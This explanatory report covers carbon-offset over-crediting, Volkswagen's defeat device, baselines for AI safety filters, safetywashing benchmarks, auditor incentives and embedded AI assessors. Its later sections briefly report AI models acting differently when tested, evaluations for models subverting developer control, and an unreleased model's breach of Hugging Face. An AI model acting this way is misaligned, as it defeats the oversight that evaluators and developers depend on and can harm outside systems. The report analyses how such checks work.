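For a forest project, the developer first predicts how much forest would disappear if nobody protected it. Until recently, developers usually based this prediction on past losses in a "reference area" that they chose themselves. The developer later measures the actual loss, subtracts it from the prediction, and converts the difference from hectares into tonnes of carbon dioxide. After an auditor checks the figures, a certifying body such as Verra, the largest, issues the credits.

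Suppose a developer predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares of forest and then observes a loss of 400. It gets credit for saving 600. But similar unprotected forest lost only 450 hectares in the same years, so the project saved only 50. The other 550 hectares were credited only because the baseline was too high. If each hectare holds 300 tonnes, the developer can sell 180,000 credits for a benefit of 15,000 tonnes.

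Even the 50 hectares may be doubtful. If the government was going to pay for the same forest patrols anyway, the project lacks additionality, because the trees would have survived without the credits. Loggers may also have moved to a neighbouring forest and cleared 20 hectares there. This is called leakage, and it would reduce the benefit to 30 hectares. A fire could also burn the protected trees ten years later, after the buyer had counted the credits against its own emissions. Offset researchers call this a failure of permanence.

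Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combine the first three in a formula:

Share of credits that are real = A × (B − P − L) ÷ C

B is the loss without the project, P the loss with it, L the leakage and C the amount credited. A is the share of the benefit that is additional, from 0 to 1. If all of the benefit is additional, A is 1 and the example gives (450 − 400 − 20) ÷ 600, or 5%. If the government would have paid for the patrols anyway, A is 0 and the result is 0%.

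### What happened in similar forests

The best-known test of forest baselines is *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, *Science*, 2023), which covers projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each project, West and colleagues searched the whole country for areas with similar terrain, tree cover and nearby deforestation. They then combined a few of these areas into a weighted mix, called a synthetic control, whose forest losses matched the project area's before the project began. If the match is good, a gap in losses after the project starts is an estimate of the project's effect.

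Eight of the 26 sites in the published analysis showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls. The 18 projects with enough public data had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only about 6% of these corresponded to real reductions. By November 2021, buyers had used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions, almost three times the number that West and colleagues could link to real reductions.

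They blame the baselines more than the work in the forests. Some developers may have extrapolated from alarming trends that no longer applied, and most baselines stayed fixed for ten years even if the local economy changed. Other developers may have inflated their predictions to sell more credits. The results can't show which errors were deliberate.

### The argument over the comparison forests

Verra had certified all of these projects. In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*, published that August, it objected that the study covered only 24 of its 93 registered forest projects and compared some of them with very different places. Projects on Colombia's Pacific coast, for example, had controls in the Amazon and the Andes. Verra also argued that researchers who build synthetic controls can pick convenient assumptions just as developers can. That is true, but unlike the developers,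 the researchers weren't selling the credits.

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) went further and called for the assessment to be retracted or heavily revised. One of them sat on an advisory group for Verra's carbon standard, but their objections are specific enough to check. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects dense rainforest, but three of its four comparison areas are mostly savanna. The project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, yet none of the comparison land was in a concession. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the matching procedure, seven project areas changed from success to failure or the reverse.

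They also criticized the satellite map, which misses some clearing and shows some that never happened. If these errors are equally common inside and outside the project, the apparent saving is the real saving multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. At the map's published rates for wet tropical forest (83% detection and 0.2% false alarms), a real saving of 50 hectares would appear as about 41. At the rates from a study of drier African regions (19% and 8%), it would appear as 5 or 6.

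Finally, Mitchard and colleagues found two calculation errors. Correcting them raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. About nine in ten credits still lack support, so the rebuttal depends on its other objections having a large effect on the estimate.

Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and co-authors provide a useful check because they used a different method, matching small patches of forest instead of whole project areas. Verra itself called their results "moderately reliable". Probst and colleagues compared Guizar-Coutiño's estimates with those of West and co-authors on 26 projects that both teams had studied. West's estimates supported 10.5% of the credits and Guizar-Coutiño's supported 18.5%, but their estimates for individual projects were only moderately correlated (0.4). Both teams found that most of the credits were not real, though they often disagreed about how well a particular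 project had done.

Later studies with larger samples reached similar totals. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries and found support for 13.2% of the tradable credits. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations of 44 projects and estimated that together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supports. A few very large projects account for much of this excess, and the average ratio per project was about four.

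Swinfield and colleagues also tested the complaint about satellite data. In 36 project areas, a public map showed more deforestation than the developers' own maps, not less. This weakens the complaint but doesn't settle it, because they tested a different map from the one in the *Science* paper and couldn't repeat the test in the reference areas. West is also a co-author of their paper. Their evidence about the reference areas is more convincing. These areas were less forested and easier to reach than the projects they were meant to represent, and people tend to clear forest they can reach. In one Peruvian case, the average travel time to the nearest healthcare, a stand-in for remoteness, was about 14 hours from the reference area and 25 from the project.

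Thirty-six of the 44 projects still reduced deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. Julia Jones, a co-author, said in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'". An inflated number shows that a company has overstated a benefit, but some of the benefit may still be real.

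### Wind farms, waste gas and stoves

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, including projects outside forestry. These projects had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. The researchers estimate that less than 16% of the projects' credits represent real emissions reductions.

| Type of project | Credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
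| Wind power in China | None detected | Similar wind farms went ahead without credits |
| Forest management in the US | None detected | Owners enrolled land that they already logged less than average |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overstated stove use and fuel savings |
| Destruction of SF6, an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% | Factories produced extra gas to destroy |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines were too high |
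| Destruction of HFC-23, another industrial greenhouse gas | 68% | Factories produced extra gas to destroy |

The waste-gas projects probably were additional, since a factory has little other reason to destroy the gas. But the credits were so valuable that some factories made more of it. Two plants produced less HFC-23 whenever the rules stopped them from claiming credits. In Russia, SF6 waste rose abruptly when plants could earn more credits by producing more waste, and reached up to 85 times the usual default values. A company can therefore inflate even a well-measured reduction by first making the problem worse.

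The 16% is less exact than it looks. Probst and colleagues count a project type's effect as zero if the studies found nothing statistically significant, which could hide a small real effect. But they leave out permanence, and including it would probably lower the figure. Their estimate also isn't independent of the forest and cookstove studies, because it uses much of the same evidence and some of the same researchers worked on both.

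The cookstove projects show how much a credit count can depend on who reports the data. These projects give families stoves that burn less wood. Under one common method, a surveyor asks whether the family used the new stove in the past week or month. If the family says yes, the project earns credits as though they had used it all the time for one to two years, with a discount if they say they also used the old stove. The surveyor works for the project, and people tend to give the answer they think the surveyor wants.

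*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries. The projects reported that families used 86% of the stoves and cooked 98% of their meals on them. Independent field studies of similar projects, which used repeated visits, photographs and stove monitors, found 58% and 52%. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of meals cooked on the stoves, which is 84% by the projects' figures and 30% by the independent ones.

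Other errors also inflated the number of credits, such as exaggerating how much of the firewood came from forests that don't grow back. A few errors lowered it, because some methods underestimated the pollution from the old fuels. Overall, the projects had received 26.7 million credits for roughly 2.9 million tonnes of real reductions, 9.2 times as many as the reductions justified. Since the corrected figures come from other households, this is an estimate for the whole group and not a measurement of any one project.

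Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found much less exaggeration under a method that meters the fuel or uses sales records. Projects using that method claimed about 1.5 times as much as they should have. There were only three of them, and the margin of error (0.6 to 2.4) includes the possibility that they claimed too little. Still, a meter avoids the problem of people telling interviewers what they want to hear, and buyers can ask for this kind of improvement.

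### Whether the new rules work better

Verra had promised in its *Response to new West et al. study in Science magazine* (2023) that a new method would address many of the concerns. It released the method, VM0048, that November. Verra's *REDD has never been easy* explains that developers no longer choose a reference area or collect their own baseline data. (REDD refers to schemes that pay for avoided deforestation.) Instead, outside data providers estimate the expected forest loss for a whole jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, and assign each project a share based on its risk. In *VM0048 after two years*, Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits, compares this to dividing a pie, because developers can no longer inflate the total.

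Brady, Brady and colleagues expect the new method to produce substantially fewer credits. Their analysis for the rating firm BeZero, *A first look at VM0048*, is based on provisional risk maps for four Brazilian states. But those credits won't necessarily be accurate. *Fewer credits, more credibility*, a student thesis from Bangor University, notes that no earlier study had assessed whether the new baselines are better. Two years after the launch, Calyx Global still described the first credits as "on the horizon".

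Swinfield and colleagues welcome the independent data providers but object that the new method still predicts future losses from the past five or six years. In places without a project, such predictions have missed the actual loss by as much as 100%. If governments join mainly when they expect deforestation to fall, the errors will favour them. Swinfield and colleagues propose issuing credits only after comparing the project with similar unprotected forest over the same years, as some standards for tree planting and forest management have begun to do.

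### How Volkswagen passed the test

Carbon offsets fail mostly because nobody can observe the baseline. Volkswagen's diesel cars didn't have this problem, because laboratories could measure their nitrogen oxide emissions against a legal limit. The laboratory measurements were correct, but they didn't match what the cars emitted on the road.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers from West Virginia University to measure how much diesel cars sold in the United States emitted in ordinary driving. The engineers fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them through cities, on motorways and up hills, mostly in California. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed within the limit.

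The US Environmental Protection Agency explained the difference in a notice of violation on September 18, 2015. Software in the cars detected the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

The road measurements alone did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the cheating software only after regulators refused to approve its models for the next year. It later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

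An auditor who repeated the official test would have confirmed Volkswagen's figures. The engineers found the problem because they changed the conditions and used their own instruments. The BMW's results also made it harder to argue that no diesel car could meet the limit on a real road.

### When harmful answers fall from 10% to 3%

Suppose an AI developer sends its old model a set of dangerous requests and gets harmful answers to 10% of them. Its new model, which has a new filter, gives harmful answers to 3%. The developer credits the filter with the fall of seven percentage points.

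The right baseline is the new model with the filter off, not the old model. If the unfiltered model would give harmful answers to 4% of the same requests, the filter accounts for one point of the drop and other changes account for the remaining six. If it would give harmful answers to 12%, the filter accounts for nine points, and the developer has understated its effect. The runs with and without the filter need to use the same requests and the same rules for what counts as harmful.

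A developer can test a filter by sending the same requests to the same model with the filter on and off. This is much easier than finding a comparison forest, which offset studies need because nobody can observe the same forest with and without the project. Safeguards that come from training are harder to test, because the developer needs a version of the model saved before that training or has to train a second model. Outsiders can rarely do either. Synthetic controls would be a poor substitute, since they need many similar cases and there are only a few frontier developers.

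The other offset questions also apply, with some adjustment:

- **Additionality:** Would the developer have added the filter anyway? If a law already required it, the filter may work perfectly well, but it is poor evidence for the value of a voluntary pledge.
- **Leakage:** Where do the blocked requests go? A user might rephrase the question, or switch to a version of the model without the filter. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰).
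- **Permanence:** Does the result last? An update can change the model's behaviour, users can share a way around the filter, and people who download an open model can remove its safeguards. A safety figure therefore needs a date and a version.

A model with a lower rate of harmful answers can still do more harm. A newer model that gives harmful answers to 3% of five million dangerous requests produces 150,000 harmful answers, while an older model that does so for 10% of one million requests produces 100,000. The newer model's answers may also be more useful to a criminal.

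Volkswagen's case shows that a test may not resemble ordinary use. AI models may behave differently when they are tested, even if nobody designed them to. Outside assessors can come closest to a road test by using ordinary accounts to send the released product requests that the developer hasn't seen. They can then measure refusals, but not how often real users get harmful answers. The developer holds the records of real use, so a figure based on them is more like the cookstove survey than the meter.

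### Benchmarks that rise with general ability

A developer may also report a higher score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. In their NeurIPS paper on safetywashing, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such scores would have risen without any safety work.

The researchers collected results for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce these results to one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

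| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −50% |
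| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as those tests did. A developer could have raised its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then presented the result as progress on safety.

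A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, even if scores on the benchmark correlate highly with capability. But crediting the safety team with a gain that would have come anyway is the same mistake as crediting a forest project with trees that nobody was going to cut down. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test could be unrelated to capability because it measures nothing useful.

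One of their examples supports comparing the same model with the safeguard on and off. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, but it also rewards accuracy. It can be a fair way to compare two methods on the same model, but across different language models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it mostly measured which model was more accurate.

These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and a benchmark that distinguished between those models may no longer distinguish between current ones. Uluırmak and Kurban, and the ICML paper *Safety Washing*, have since described flaws in safety tests that a correlation with capability wouldn't necessarily reveal.

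In the 2024 data, capability was also negatively correlated with some safety scores. More capable models, for example, more often told users what they wanted to hear. If a new model would do this 15% of the time without extra safety training and does it 10% of the time with it, the training lowers the rate by five percentage points. A reader who only compared the new model with an older one that also had a 10% rate would wrongly conclude that the training had no effect.

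## Weighing certificates, labels and outside assessors

A shopper can't measure a car's exhaust or visit a plantation, but someone else can do it and vouch for the result with a label. In a well-run certification scheme, one organization writes a standard and a separate certifier inspects companies against it. An accreditation body then checks that the certifier is competent. Companies that pass can use the label, and they lose it if they fail a later inspection. The EU now bans sustainability labels not backed by such a scheme.

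A company benefits just as much from a label it hasn't earned, so a label's value to buyers depends on how hard it is to get without meeting the standard.

### The gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, was once very easy to get. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a test of the label by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO investigators invented four manufacturers and applied for certification of 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and never answered about the other three.

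The approved products included a gas-powered alarm clock and a "room air cleaner", which the investigators illustrated with a picture of a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies contacted two of the fake firms about buying their products, because Energy Star listed the firms as partners.

The programme relied mostly on what manufacturers said about their own products. Officials told the GAO that tests of products already on sale, and manufacturers reporting their rivals, kept standards up. The GAO didn't examine those later checks, so its test shows how easily a dishonest company could get the label but gives little evidence of how many real products carried it wrongly. Since 2011 the programme has required laboratory tests and a review by an independent certifier, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier.

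### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what that payment does comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires its more polluting factories to submit environmental audits. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly split 473 plants into two groups. In 240 plants the old system continued. In the other 233, they changed four things over two years:

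1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

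Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants covered by the new rules, where someone else chose and paid them. This is strong evidence that the incentives were the problem.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate improvement that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator received the audit reports and could fine or close a plant, so an honest report could lead to a penalty.

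The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat checks, for example. But a related experiment suggests that more checking isn't enough. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues report that the same regulator more than doubled its own inspections of a random group of plants. Inspectors cited more violations, but they were no more likely to find the extreme polluters or impose costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

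Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found a similar pattern beyond Gujarat in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit or when the same person had audited the factory before. These are correlations, so part of the difference could arise because better factories are more willing to pay, or because factories improve between visits.

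### How labels compete

A company that can choose its checker can choose a lenient one. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) looked at 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

Competition between labels can do harm even if nobody cheats. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) presents a mathematical model in which a campaign group offers a strict label and an industry association offers an easier one. In the model, both labels are accurate and buyers understand them, but adding the easier label can still leave the environment worse off.

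In an invented example, five firms hold the strict label and each cuts its pollution by 10 tonnes, for a total of 50. The industry then launches a label that requires a cut of only 3 tonnes. Two of the five firms switch to it, because it brings in somewhat less money but costs much less to earn, and the total cut falls by 14 tonnes to 36. Each new firm that joins the easier label adds 3 tonnes, so four new firms bring the total to 48, and five bring it to 51. The second label therefore helps only if it attracts enough firms that were doing nothing to make up for the firms that switch from the strict label.

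Buyers often don't know what a label requires. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) modelled this in *Label Confusion* and found that extra labels can leave buyers with less information, because a buyer who sees a seal can't tell whether the company passed a hard test or an easy one.

### Certified palm oil

A company can also meet a standard honestly without much changing in practice. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), whose members include growers, buyers and environmental groups, runs the main label for palm oil. Oil palm plantations have replaced large areas of tropical forest.

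In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018) used satellite data from 2001 to 2015 to compare certified and uncertified oil palm plantations. They reported that certification cut yearly forest loss by about a third, from an expected 9.8% to 6.6%. But most plantations had little forest left by the time they received the label, and in 2015 certified land held less than 1% of the forest remaining in Indonesia's oil palm plantations. Certification had no detectable effect on fires or on the loss of forest on peat, which stores a lot of carbon.

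In the same year, Morgans, Meijaard and colleagues published a less favourable study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of palm oil certification in delivering multiple sustainability objectives*. They compared plantations in Indonesian Borneo on measures including orangutan numbers, fires, local wealth and crop yields. Yields tended to be higher on certified plantations, but none of the differences from uncertified plantations was statistically significant.

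The two results are compatible. The label seems to have slowed clearing where there was still forest to clear, but it was easiest to get for plantations that had already cleared their forest. A buyer who took the label to mean that a product had saved forest would usually have been wrong. The RSPO tightened its rules on deforestation in late 2018, so neither study shows how well the current standard works.

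In *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2015), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, accused auditing firms of carrying out substandard assessments and, in some cases, of helping plantation companies hide violations. The plantation companies had hired their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat had.

### Six questions for any assessor

These studies suggest what to ask about anyone who vouches for an AI developer:

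1. **Who selects the assessor?** A developer that chooses can avoid assessors with a reputation for being strict.
2. **Who pays?** An assessor that needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be kind.
3. **What can the assessor see?** An inspector who sees only the paperwork can confirm only the paperwork.
4. **Who may publish?** A bad result that stays private puts little pressure on the developer.
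5. **Who may redact?** The power to remove evidence can protect real secrets or hide embarrassing ones.
6. **Who rechecks?** In Gujarat, the false reports came to light because someone measured again.

The terms on which outside assessors work have changed quickly. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit. METR had signed confidentiality agreements, lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. As recently as October 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it didn't, and it made no redactions.

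The table gives the answers for four arrangements in 2026.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Government institutes | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | The government runs the institute; developers agree to take part | The company hires a certifier |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | METR and Transluce take no money from OpenAI, which covers Transluce's computing costs | Taxpayers | The company |
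| What access? | Employee-like | A scope agreed with each assessor | Models that developers share, sometimes before release | Policies, records and staff, within a scope the company defines |
| Who may publish? | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The assessors; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | The institute, which publishes selectively | The company shows the certificate and can keep the audit report private |
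| Who may redact? | Anthropic, for sensitive information; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo and Transluce can explain their effect | The institute withholds sensitive details | No one needs to if the report stays private |
| Who rechecks? | No regular recheck announced | No regular recheck announced; a board committee gets Transluce's full findings | No regular recheck; the UK and US institutes have tested some models together | The certifier returns yearly, and an accreditation body oversees the certifier |

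### METR inside Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR sent six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

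METR meets the financial test fairly well. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free model use. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, is a harder case. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude.

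Anthropic has already used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason, that the information could accelerate other AI developers, is both a safety reason and a commercial one.

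METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than deleting material without saying so, because readers know where they are relying on METR's judgment, even though they still have to rely on it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed with that criticism.

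*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the assessor Transluce, likewise states that its access will not be comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. They can ask for more access as they go, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It would be good for other assessors to publish this too, since readers can also learn from what a company refuses.

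The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Some of the worst problems could appear in a model that OpenAI uses but hasn't released, and the public would not learn of them from Transluce's report. The OpenAI board's safety committee would still learn of them because it gets the full report.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. This guards against publishing gossip, but it gives OpenAI some control over whether its own staff's testimony is published.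 Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often accept such delays because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. This reason for delay is weaker for a finding that nobody could exploit, such as a missed test.

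METR plans to examine the systems that monitor OpenAI's models and misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. It will also publish some of those findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but a reader should still treat Goodfire more as a supplier than as an auditor.

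### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, and its staff can handle classified information about weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models. But they have worked largely through voluntary agreements, such as those the US center signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, so a developer that disliked the results could cooperate less.

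The British institute, then under its earlier name, wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would publish only selected results. A developer that mentions government testing in a system card is therefore reporting that a test took place, but the reader still has to find out what the institute concluded.

Public money can also connect bodies that look separate. The British institute helps fund METR, so a developer that cites both is citing two financially linked assessors. This link matters less than payment from the developer would, because the institute has no obvious reason to want a favourable result.

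### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. To get certified, a company hires a certifier, which reviews its documents and then checks whether staff follow them. ISO, which publishes the standard, does not issue certificates. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

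The certificate applies to the management system. It sets no limit on how often a model may give harmful answers, and two certified companies can tolerate very different levels of risk. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it was among the first frontier developers to be certified. The certification is decent evidence that the company has working procedures, but a model could pass through all of them and still be dangerous.

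ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, works in the same way and has a longer record. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than the others. Good procedures can therefore help even if the standard demands no particular result. The researchers could measure this because the facilities had to report their toxic emissions to the government. Nobody has a similar record of harm from AI models, so it would be much harder to find out whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes them safer.

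### Close access and dependence

The case for putting assessors inside a company is strong. Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the breach of Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's unreleased models, because the problem arose much earlier. Risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which an outsider can't see by sending the models questions. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but its argument holds regardless.

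Outside assessors can find mistakes even with limited access. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that judged the danger of a model automating research to be very low. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse, and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, so a reader who saw only that METR agreed would have missed these criticisms.

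An assessor's closeness to AI companies can also make it less independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. He thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

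Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's criticism of the February report is evidence against the idea that METR is easily swayed. His concern about staff numbers still seems right. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In the factory audits, auditors who returned to the same factory reported fewer violations, which is a reason to worry about familiarity too. Rotating the staff would help, but few people have the expertise.

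Assessors that charge nothing depend on donors, who may lose interest, and an assessor that can't afford enough staff will miss things. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in more established industries. Gujarat's central pool avoids relying on either charity or direct payment by the company being assessed. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund that somebody else controls, in proportion to how much computing power they use.

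Random assignment would be harder to copy, because few groups can do this work and there are only a handful of developers to assign them to. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, suggests another protection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that other scientists can tell which are competent and which are too friendly. A developer can easily limit what assessors publish, as Anthropic's redactions in November show.

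Where the evidence has to stay secret, a second assessor with the same access could repeat a random sample of the first one's work. This check would be less exact than the one in Gujarat, where engineers only had to measure the same chimney again, because two teams might reasonably disagree about how dangerous a model is. But the second team could still rerun a test or recount a survey. A developer could also borrow the GAO's method and plant a known fault in a test model or a set of records, without telling the assessors, to see whether they find it.

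## Reading company ratings that disagree

An outside assessor examines one company closely, whereas a rating agency scores hundreds or thousands from a distance. The best-known example is ESG ratings, which cover companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Investors use them to decide which shares to buy, and by 2020 more than 3,000 investors, together holding over $100 trillion, had pledged to take ESG information into account. Several organizations now rate AI developers in a similar way. A single score saves the reader a lot of work, but different raters may give the same company very different scores.

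### How far ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies by six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. For each pair of agencies, the researchers calculated a correlation, which is 1 if the two ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlations between ESG ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Sustainalytics and Moody's agreed most, while KLD and MSCI agreed least with the others. Agreement was higher on environmental matters (0.53 on average) than on governance (0.30). By comparison, the researchers put the correlation between credit ratings at 0.99. Credit raters all try to predict whether a borrower will fail to repay, but ESG raters don't share a definition of what they are measuring.

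A company that Sustainalytics placed in its top 10% could be below average according to another agency. An investor who consulted only one agency wouldn't know that the ratings disagreed.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Two raters can disagree because they look at different things, measure the same thing differently, or have different views of what matters most. Berg and colleagues call these differences scope, measurement and weight.

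Two raters assess a mining company. A score of 0 means average for all companies, and the rating is found by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results.

| Item | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 20 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Worker safety | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | Not covered | – | −20 | 0.2 |
| **Rating** | **17** | | **1** | |

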